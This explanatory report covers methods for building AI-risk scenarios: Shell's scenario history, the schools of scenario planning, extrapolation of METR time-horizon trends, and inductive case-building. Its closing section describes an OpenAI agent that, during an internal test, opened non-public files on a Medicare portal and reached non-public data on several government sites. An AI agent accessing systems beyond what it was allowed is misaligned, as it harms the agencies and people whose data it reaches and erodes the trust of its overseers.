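# Building scenarios for AI risk: illustrative cases and trend extrapolation

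## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold and what would cause it. Military planners, policy analysts and company strategists have written scenarios since the 1950s, mostly to prepare for decisions whose results they could not foresee. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also write them because many of the events that worry them have no close precedent. They also extrapolate measured trends, which is a separate method that goes wrong for different reasons.

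The word "scenario" has no settled definition. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) traces complaints about the confusion back to 1991. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) found more than two dozen definitions in the literature and reduced them to two kinds of product, a description of a future state and a story of how such a state might come about. The story matters more for work on risk, because a description of the end state alone doesn't show where anyone could intervene.

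Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* reports a stricter working definition from Spaniol and Rowland. Under this definition, a scenario is set in the future, refers to forces outside the organisation, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. A single story about AI with dates attached fails the last condition, though it is commonly called a scenario. Bishop and colleagues also distinguish scenario development, which is making the stories, from scenario planning, which is the whole project that includes them.

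### One question put in four ways

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own) now succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours, and that six months ago the figure was one hour. The question is how long a task they will be able to complete two years from now.

| Kind of statement | An answer of that kind | What would count against it |
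|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The figure doubled in six months. Four more doublings give 32 hours. | Later measurements leave the curve. |
| Projection | If a shortage of computing power stretches each doubling to a year, the figure reaches 8 hours. | The shortage comes and the figure is far from 8. |
| Forecast | There is a 60% chance that the figure will exceed 20 hours on a named date. | Over many such forecasts, outcomes do not match the stated chances. |
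| Scenario | Agents take on day-long tasks. A software firm's reviewers fall behind and stop checking the changes. A fault reaches its customers, and the firm's insurer insists on human approval again. | One of the steps could not follow from the step before it. |

An extrapolation extends a measured trend beyond the data, and the analyst has to choose the form of the curve. If a measure rises from 1 hour to 2 hours in six months, doubling every six months and adding one hour every six months fit the data equally well, but two years later the first gives 32 hours and the second gives 6. A projection works out what follows from stated assumptions, whether or not its author believes they will hold. Either result becomes a forecast when someone asserts that it will happen, or how probable it is, in terms that others can later score.

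The scenario in the table has no probability attached. It is useful because it describes a causal chain in which reviewers fall behind before the fault spreads, so a manager who reads it knows to check whether reviewers are keeping up. Writers can also use the label "scenario" to avoid having a prediction scored for accuracy. A writer who gives a date and defends it as the most likely one has made a forecast, and it should be scored even if the writer calls it a scenario.

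Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, made the best-known case for preferring scenarios. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous precisely because they are often right. In his view, they assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at the major shifts, when a company needs them most. As an example, he cited five prominent forecasters of the American economy, whose median forecast in the summer of 1981 was 2.1% growth for 1982. Output fell by 1.8%. This is good evidence that forecasters miss turning points, but it doesn't show that scenario writers catch them, because Wack did not compare the two.

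### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

Much of the confusion about scenarios comes from mixing up four judgements about the future. A future is possible if nothing known rules it out, plausible if experts judge that it could happen given what they know, probable if somebody has reason to think it likely, and preferred if somebody wants it. A future can easily meet one of these descriptions without meeting another. For example, a safety team may prefer a future that it thinks improbable, and may find a disaster plausible without being able to estimate its probability.

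Plausibility is the hardest of the four to define. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, describe it as a shared sense of what is broadly reasonable, which a group negotiates, so it depends on who is in the group. At Shell, Wack at first let his team consider any scenario that logical reasoning could not show to be implausible. According to Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, he later decided that this rule let in too many scenarios to be effective. A stricter rule has drawbacks too, and some writers whom Crawford cites include far-fetched, hypothetical scenarios because planners tend to neglect unlikely or unwelcome events.

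A typology by Börjeson and colleagues, which Bishop and colleagues summarise, sorts scenarios by purpose. Analysts use predictive scenarios to find out what will happen, exploratory ones to find out what can happen, and normative ones to find out how to reach a given target. For AI agents in a software firm, a predictive scenario would describe the expected course of adoption. Such a scenario is a forecast in story form, and readers should judge it as a forecast. An exploratory set would follow several courses, including one in which review breaks down. A normative scenario would start with a firm that uses agents safely in 2030 and work back through the steps that led there, which is called backcasting.

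The term "normative" also needs care, because four of the eight earlier typologies that Crawford compared use it in different senses, such as whether analysts include their own values or how involved an organisation is.

Computing researchers use scenarios mainly to explore. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers from the decade to January 2025 that used scenarios to think about new technologies. Twenty-one dealt mainly with AI, all but one of them from 2022 or later. Across the 59 papers, researchers used scenarios for five purposes, none of which was to score a prediction: to learn what stakeholders need, to let marginalised groups imagine technologies of their own, to provoke ethical reflection, to anticipate threats, and to explore how people would receive a product before its launch.

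### Two meanings of "inductive"

In logic, induction means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Extending a trend is induction in this sense, such as inferring that a figure will double in the next period because it doubled in each past one. Scenario practitioners instead use "inductive" for building a scenario up from particular events, signals and causal links, and "deductive" for choosing a framework of uncertainties and deriving the scenarios from it.

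The two senses of "inductive" are easy to confuse in work on AI. An analyst who extends a curve of AI performance is reasoning inductively in the logician's sense, but has not built an inductive scenario in the practitioners' sense. In the rest of this report, "inductive" always has the practitioners' sense, and extending a trend is called "extrapolation".

An old warning applies to the logician's sense. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, point out that similar events recur with small but important differences, and that unprecedented events can occur. They give this as a reason to build scenarios rather than rely on projection from the past. The warning also applies to scenarios built from particular events, if the builder takes those events only from the historical record.

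### Kahn, Wack and the oil crisis

The physicist Herman Kahn worked from 1948 to 1961 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the military. There he urged people to "think the unthinkable", beginning with the consequences of nuclear war. Drawing on archives, Turnbull (2022) recounts in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* that Kahn then founded the Hudson Institute to sell such methods to companies, and that Shell was an early client. In France, Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel developed a similar practice at the same time.

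Shell's planners turned to scenarios because their forecasting system disappointed them. From 1965 the company ran its Unified Planning Machinery, which extrapolated past performance six years ahead. Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, instead combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French rules on oil, to produce four scenarios, but he found them too obvious to help with any decision.

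To address this, he separated what was still uncertain from what past events had already determined. He wrote that if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone can tell that high water will reach the towns downstream within days. He looked for conditions in the oil market with similarly predictable effects. His team sorted the exporting countries by the size of their reserves and their ability to spend the income, and found none that had both large reserves and many uses for the money. A country with huge reserves and little use for more money had good reason to leave oil in the ground, regardless of Western demand forecasts.

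In September 1972 the team showed top management six scenarios. Three assumed that supply would be disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement came up for renegotiation. The other three assumed that enough oil would arrive, and the team wrote them largely to show how much luck that would take. An embargo disrupted supply in October 1973, earlier than the first three scenarios had assumed.

In a history of its scenarios, Shell (2013) credits those of 1973 with gains "running into the billions of dollars", from selling refineries and installations or deciding not to replace them. Wilkinson and Kupers, who had both worked for Shell and interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario operation, say they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies did. Their admission deserves more weight than the company's own figure because they were insiders.

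Even if Shell did profit, the episode would be weak evidence for the method. Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned governments of shortages, and Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* mentions a BP study that forecast a supply constraint imposed by the exporting countries. Shell's date was off by two years. According to Wack, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios, so other causes may explain much of whatever Shell gained. A team that presents six futures also has a fair chance that one of them will resemble what happens. Calculating a hit rate would require counting the rest of the 34 rounds of scenarios and updates that Shell produced up to 2013, including a 1977 "Carter Miracle" scenario in which the American president's moral leadership restores confidence.

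The way the story spread is another reason for caution. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) describes a "mythologization" that followed Wack's 1985 articles and continued with his successor Peter Schwartz, who took the method into consulting. The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios changed Shell's operations at all, but Turnbull, who read Wack's papers, concludes that the scenarios did influence the company. The safest reading is that the scenarios got some managers thinking about a disruption before it came. Nobody can tell from this case whether a good forecaster would have served them as well.

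### Three schools

Scenario planning split into different methods as it spread. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005), the standard review, repeats another author's description of the result as "methodological chaos". Later writers draw on this review to divide the methods into three schools.

Intuitive logics is the school that developed at Shell. A group of managers, usually with an outside facilitator, identifies the forces that drive the environment and writes several plausible stories without assigning them probabilities. In the basic version, their own organisation does not act in the stories, which describe the conditions it would have to survive. Bishop and colleagues credit Wack with the grid of two crossed uncertainties that now dominates this school. Wilkinson and Kupers disagree, and Wack's verdict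 on his own French grid supports them. They argue that such deductive grids were never core to Shell's practice and became famous through Schwartz's consultancy, the Global Business Network.

The French prospective school (*la prospective*) starts from the future that people want and works out how to bring it about. Michel Godet later gave it a set of computer tools. The probabilistic modified trends school of Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon starts from numbers. In trend impact analysis, the analyst extrapolates a trend and then adjusts the curve for events that could disturb it, weighting each event by its probability. In cross-impact analysis, the analyst estimates how one event would change the chances of the others.

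Reviewers disagree about the role of probability in the French school. Crawford calls the school preference-based, while Wright and colleagues group it with the probabilistic school because both look for the most probable scenarios. Both descriptions can be true, since the French school's goal comes from values, but Godet's tools include a form of cross-impact analysis, which uses probabilities.

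### The order of work

Published versions of intuitive logics alone run from five steps to fifteen or more. Most exercises, of whatever school, can follow seven.

1. Settle the question, and tie it to a decision that somebody has to take. "What will AI do to our firm?" is too loose; "Should agents change our payment software without review?" will do. Joseph Jaworski, who headed Shell's team in the 1990s, spent his first six months interviewing more than 100 executives, for three or four hours each, to learn what worried them.

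2. Set the horizon by how long the decision binds. Shell moved from six years to fifteen for its experimental studies because oil projects outlasted the shorter plan. Fast-moving quantities pull the other way: in the invented software example, two years already hold four doublings.

3. Choose the method to suit the purpose. An analyst can extend a trend, build upwards from events, derive a set from a framework of uncertainties, or work back from a goal.

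4. Draft the scenarios, and keep them few. Shell began with six or seven and had come down to three by the mid-1970s, but managers then took the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 two became the norm.

5. Test every causal step and every number. One of Shell's optimistic scenarios of 1972 needed 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. Once the team had written those figures down, Wack could dismiss it as an impossibility.

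6. Use the scenarios on a real plan. Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to check their current strategies against two disruption scenarios, with a hopeful one as a sensitivity check.

7. Review them on the evidence. The team names early indicators in advance, observable facts that would show which scenario events are approaching, and somebody has to keep watching them. Scenarios also go stale. Wilkinson and Kupers warn that people cling to familiar ones and begin to think inside them, which is why Shell gave up its fixed timetable and now updates, discards or replaces its scenarios as the need arises.

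## When to extend a trend and when to describe cases

The choice of method (step three above) often depends on whether a measured trend can answer the question. Practitioners who avoid extrapolation give four reasons: the result depends on the curve and period the analyst picks, the causes of a trend can end or strengthen, a metric is not the same as real-world impact, and there is no data on unprecedented events. People often lump these reasons together as the complaint that progress isn't linear, which rules out only straight-line extrapolation.

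### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the dispute in AI concerns one chart, which the nonprofit METR publishes and which shows the time horizons of AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff give the same tasks to AI agents and to skilled people, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They time the people and record how often each model succeeds. For each model they then fit a curve:

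p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. This measures how hard a task the model can manage, though the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The estimate is based on a test suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

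### One starting point and four answers

Suppose an analyst starts from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and asks what the best models will manage 730 days later, in early 2028.

To extend the trend as a straight line, the analyst needs one earlier point. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The horizon rose by about 11.9 hours in the 1,059 days between the two releases, or 0.0113 hours a day. Another 730 days at that pace adds 8.2 hours.

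For an exponential curve, the analyst needs a doubling time, d, and calculates 12 × 2^(730/d). METR (2026) gave three doubling times in January, when it released a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. They differ only in the year where the fit begins.

| What the analyst extends | Doublings in 730 days | Horizon in early 2028 | In working months of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 | not applicable | about 20 hours | 0.1 |
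| Doubling every 196.5 days (fit from 2019) | 3.7 | about 158 hours | 0.9 |
| Doubling every 130.8 days (fit from 2023) | 5.6 | about 575 hours | 3.4 |
| Doubling every 88.6 days (fit from 2024) | 8.2 | about 3,600 hours | 22 |

The highest answer is about 180 times the lowest. The suite could not confirm even the 20 hours, because METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The three doubling times predate a correction that METR made to its fitting procedure on 3 March 2026. The old procedure penalized steep curves, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. METR reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour starting value already includes the correction, so the table combines old rates with a new starting point. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts a later set of METR's results, covering 26 models up to April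 2026. These give doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, which change the answers to about 177 and 606 hours. The correction alone should have lengthened the doubling times, so newer models probably explain why they are slightly shorter.

The choice of period matters so much because the frontier hardly moved for a year. Two versions of GPT-4 from March and November 2023 score 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, and *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) still puts the best models at about 4 minutes in March 2024. A line from GPT-4's release to Opus 4.6 gives one doubling every 138 days, while a line from March 2024 to the same end point gives one about every 93 days. The fit can't determine whether the flat year belongs in the trend, because that depends on a judgement about what changed in 2024.

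The choice of tasks also affects the projection. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models in the two fits also differed slightly. The shorter doubling time alone raises the projection from about 256 hours to 575. METR's interval for the new estimate is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to projections between 280 and 1,360 hours.

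Errors in the starting value matter less than errors in the slope, so an analyst with limited time should spend it on the slope. On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 scores 7 hours 11 minutes, which is 40% lower. Starting from that value would lower every exponential answer in the table by 40%. That is three quarters of a doubling, so at the 130.8-day rate the model's successors would reach any given level only about three months later.

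### Objections to straight lines and objections to all curves

The word "linear" can be confusing in this debate because it is used in two senses. In a January note on the limitations of the time-horizon work, published by METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind that work stands by "a linear extrapolation of this trend" that reaches a one-month horizon in 2030. He means a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which is an exponential curve in hours. The Government Office for Science says scenarios help people think beyond linear forecasts by showing how trends and uncertainties interact. That objection applies to following any single path, whether it is a straight line or a doubling curve.

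The narrower objection, that AI doesn't improve by a constant amount each year, is correct for this measure. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic fits for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the linear curve or the hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This objection is a reason to extrapolate with a different curve rather than to stop extrapolating.

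An AI able to do everything a person can do would arguably have no upper limit on task length, which would mean the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Nobody has much data on how much faster. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. According to METR, changing that parameter can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

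An S-shaped curve, which levels off, is also hard to fit because its left side looks exponential. Small differences in early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR rejects this curve because it has seen no slowdown. That is a fair reason not to fit one, but weak evidence that no ceiling exists, since a distant ceiling would not show in the data yet.

The exponential reading treats each tenfold increase in task length as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, using 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of about an hour. This may explain some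 of the fast growth in fits that start in 2023 or 2024, which would make the 3,600-hour answer the least trustworthy in the table. Outside the flat stretch, difficulty does rise roughly with the logarithm of task length, so the exponential reading has better support there.

### When the causes of a trend change

A fitted curve doesn't show why the figure rose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, lists this as the main limit of trend extrapolation. Like the forecasts that Wack criticised, an extrapolation misses breakthroughs and plateaus. The review mentions several possible causes of a long slowdown, including a shortage of computing power, tighter credit and a public backlash.

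Reinforcement learning is a likely example of a cause that could weaken. In this kind of training, developers reward a model for correct results, and it works best where software can check them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has driven gains in coding and mathematics. If part of the recent pace came from giving reinforcement learning a larger share of the computing budget, that part will fade once the share can't grow much further, but a curve extended from past results would not show the slowdown. In "Slow Burn", one of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, progress slows after 2028 for three reasons that a reader can look for today: computing power is scarce, current designs reach their limits, and good data on specialised work is hard to get.

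Causes can also strengthen. From August to October 2026 METR examined internal data at Anthropic, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports what it found. By October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. As Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the mechanism, a better model does more of the research, so the next model arrives sooner and does more again. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

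The evidence for this is hard to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public version, and METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Still, the estimate shows the problem with simply doubling the old rate and extending it. If AI progress is speeding up AI research, the rate will change again, and if the speed-up had a temporary cause, the rate will fall back. A scenario builder can describe both cases and ask what would be visible first in each.

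### From a metric to its effects

A projected horizon of 158 hours doesn't mean that a company could hand a month's work to an AI agent. METR gives several reasons. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Horizons measured by the same method also differ between fields, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

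METR likens the people in its comparison to new hires or freelance contractors, since they see each task with little context. An employee who knows the project would be faster. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with clear success criteria that software can score, and AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, Infobae reports. METR estimated that the company's overall progress had sped up about twofold. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. If METR's estimate is right, a scenario that used the employees' figure as the speed of AI progress could overstate it about sixfold.

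Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, based on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. The period is short, and the tasks employees choose to delegate are a different sample from the tasks testers design. But the data concern actual work, which is what most scenarios are about.

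*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in METR's own tests, which now include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An analyst who extends the coding trend to all AI research would miss this difference.

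Even a reliable measure of capability doesn't show how that capability will spread or affect society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the stage when a capability exists somewhere from the stage when products and workflows include it and the stage when society begins to change measurably. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the delays of earlier technologies are a poor guide to those of AI. An AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

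A capability trend therefore leaves out the middle of a scenario. In the previous section's invented software firm, the trend could show when agents will manage day-long tasks, but not whether the reviewers will then stop checking. That depends on staffing, deadlines and who gets blamed for a fault. The writer has to describe a case to fill in that part.

### Events that have left no data

The last objection applies most widely. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet, for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It argues that analysts of the most advanced AI not only lack probabilities but can't list all the events to which they would want to assign them. With a new drug, by contrast, doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and what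 it costs.

A standard insurance model shows where this does harm. The total loss up to some date is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, an insurer needs to know how often events occur and how their losses are distributed, which requires some idea of what an event would be. For car accidents, the insurer can get this information from past losses. For a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened, there are no values of Z to average, and no choice of curve can make up for the missing data.

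In 2024 the American terrorism insurance programme gave insurers a detailed description of a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and asked what they would lose on property, interrupted business and injured workers. The event was invented, but the description gave a place, a time and a wind direction, so underwriters could look up their policies and calculate the losses. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, with one team writing detailed accounts of catastrophes and another estimating their probability and cost. In their terms, each account moves an event from the unimagined to the imagined, so that an analyst can at least begin to estimate it.

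They also show, in a mathematical model, that this process beats an estimate from observed events alone, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about what it costs to write and evaluate scenarios. Describing an event also does not make it more likely. An insurer can use the Atlanta exercise to estimate how much it could lose, but not how often to expect such a loss.

Extrapolation can project a familiar quantity to values beyond the data, so the Lucretius problem is not an objection to every such projection, though it is sometimes treated as one. A time horizon of 575 hours would be unprecedented, but it is only a larger value of something METR has measured for years. Extrapolation can't produce a kind of event that is missing from the record, such as the first time an insurer refuses to cover code that no person has read.

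### Why extrapolation still deserves a place

Still, some AI trends have been very regular. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Even at the lower rate, it would grow about a billionfold in 15 years. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its computing power and data, have also held across several orders of magnitude. Outsiders can partly observe the causes of the growth in computing power, such as hardware economics and companies' investment, so an analyst can check them before assuming that the growth will continue.

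The slope of METR's trend is also more reliable than the individual measurements. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The second objection affects the horizons more than the doubling time. If the people METR timed were all slower than typical professionals by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the slope would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the calculation, including uncertainty about the human times. Individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

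Progress has been similarly fast on tasks other than METR's own. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. This partly answers the complaint that METR's tasks are contrived, though these other tests also favour questions with checkable answers.

An extrapolation can also turn out wrong in public. Some researchers measured how well models do without writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, they predicted that the time horizon for such answers could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the bottom of the full range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes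 predicted for 2028. One miss is little evidence of how accurate such forecasts generally are, but the researchers could see within months that theirs was too low.

METR's first published trend was also too slow. It had horizons doubling every seven months, which implies growth of about 2.4 times in nine months. METR reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after it published the trend. Both misses concern test results, so they are compatible with Naam's evidence that people overestimate real-world effects. Together, they suggest treating capability and its use separately in scenarios, since a writer may need a steep curve for capability and a much flatter one for use.

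Extending a trend also protects writers from their own preferences. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning around "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", and Shell's managers did much the same when they took the middle of three scenarios as their best guess. A group writing AI scenarios can do this without noticing, since moderate progress sounds reasonable. Suppose the group settles on agents that manage 100-hour tasks in early 2028, which may feel bold. Starting from 12 hours, that requires just over three doublings in 730 days, or one every 239 days, which is slower than METR's rate for the whole period since 2019. The group may be right, but it has assumed a slowdown and should explain the cause.

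### Choosing a method for a given question

The Government Office for Science combined the two approaches. It sorted its five scenarios for 2030 by whether the rate of AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and used METR's data as one of many sources. It says its high-capability scenarios are "not a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark" and also rest on expert judgement. Two of the five, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", assume the same continued progress. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in the second, firms remove people from most tasks and displace many workers. A minister deciding which to prepare for would learn almost nothing from a better capability curve. But the office gives no likelihoods, so nobody can later score the scenarios as a forecast.

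Extending a trend is generally suitable when the answer is an amount or a date, provided someone has measured that quantity the same way for several doublings and there is reason to expect its causes to last as long as the projection. Describing cases is more suitable when the answer is an event, a sequence of causes or a human reaction. Both methods are needed when a decision depends on how people will respond once a measured quantity reaches some level.

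| Question | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power will the largest training runs use in two years? | Trend | The series goes back to 2010, and investment plans give some warning of a change. |
| How long a software task will agents complete half the time in two years? | Trend, with several rates | The measure exists, but the period and the task set change the answer greatly. |
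| How could a firm lose control of code that it no longer reviews? | Cases | The answer is a chain of causes, and no series measures it. |
| What would an insurer owe after a kind of AI accident that has never happened? | Cases first, then estimates | Nobody can price an event before someone has described it. |
| When should a ministry expect agents to reduce the hiring of junior programmers? | Both | A trend gives the capability, while hiring depends on costs, trust and the law. |

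When a question needs both a trend and cases, the trend should come first and supply more than one level of capability. The writer then describes what people do at each level, and adds a slower path only if they can name its cause. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying plans to observable triggers, such as when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. If two working weeks count as 80 hours, Opus 4.6 was 2.7 doublings short of that at 50% success. AI systems would reach 80 hours in October 2026 if the doubling time is 88.6 days, in January 2027 if it is 130.8 days, and in July 2027 if it is 196.5 days. These dates are far enough apart for measurements to show which doubling time is closest, but only if the test includes tasks that long, and METR's early 2026 suite had none.

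## Building a scenario upwards from particular events

In inductive construction, a scenario writer first works out chains of causes, and the scenario's theme emerges from them. Kees van der Heijden, a former Shell planner, described this approach in *Scenarios: The Art of Strategic Conversation* (1996). The book also describes a deductive approach and an incremental one, which starts from the future an organisation already expects.

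Bishop and colleagues found that most published methods concentrate on the logic of a scenario and hardly cover the central task, which is writing the story. Still, several techniques in their catalogue each help with one step of the inductive procedure.

### From events to a story

The writer first collects events and signals relevant to the question, such as incidents, court rulings, product launches and changes in company policy, and records a date and a source for each. The collection should also include events that went well, because accidents alone can only lead to a scenario about an accident.

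The next step is to link causes to effects. A futures wheel puts one event in the middle of a page, its direct effects in a ring around it, and the effects of those effects in a second ring. This produces many consequences but doesn't put them in order. Divergence mapping, which Willis Harman described in 1976, arranges events by time. A group thinks up events that could change the future (up to 22 in Harman's version) and places them on a fan of four arcs, with later periods further out. It then joins earlier events to later ones wherever the sequence is plausible, and each path across the fan is a possible storyline.

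A writer working forwards easily finds a chain of events convincing because each step suggests the next. It helps to work backwards as well, asking what must have happened before each event. John Anderson used this method at NASA, where he had engineers imagine a one-day mission to Jupiter, far beyond the ability of any existing rocket. They listed the technologies the mission would have needed, then what each of those would have needed, until they reached research they could start soon. In a risk scenario, working backwards exposes missing causes. In the invented software firm, for example, a fault reaches customers only if no test catches it, so the writer has to explain why none did. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener suggested also asking what each actor could do at each step to prevent or divert the next one.

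By now there are usually more chains than anyone will read, so the writer groups those that share a driving force or an actor. In a technique called Sociovision, analysts group the branches of a tree of possible events this way, and each group becomes one scenario.

The writer waits until this point to turn a group into a story with actors, dates and decisions. Peter Schwartz thought scenarios draw on a small number of plots, such as winners and losers, or challenge and response. A familiar plot is easy to follow, but it can lead the writer to add a villain or a rescue that none of the chains supports.

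The last step is to list the assumptions and mark every link as fact, inference or invention. A link is a fact if a source documents it, and an inference if the writer can state a reason, based on documented facts, to expect it. Any other link is an invention, even if it sounds reasonable.

### The Medicare portal

Suppose a government has to decide whether AI developers must report incidents to one central office or may keep contacting each affected agency themselves. Australia was considering mandatory reporting in October 2026, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had been slow to report that one of its agents had opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that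 the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old test and training runs. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | 83 |
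| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness and rates the impact as low. The agency takes the portal offline. | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. | 92 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, probably because it was still that day in California. In an internal test, OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending, and the company found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

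OpenAI took up to 54 of the 92 days to find the intrusion and at least 29 more to report it, and the last nine passed inside government. A rule requiring immediate notice would therefore have saved about a month, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the intrusion any sooner.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports a second reason, that staff saw a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That may explain why they wrote to an inbox for security tips and not to a minister. Both reasons come from Kwon, speaking for the company, so it is an inference that they caused the delay.

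The number of agencies involved changed as more evidence came in. In September the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, said that contact with three other agencies' websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. According to the November account, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three agencies Marles mentioned before it turned to the Medicare portal. Anyone who built a scenario in September would have recorded a single affected agency as fact, so each event needs a date.

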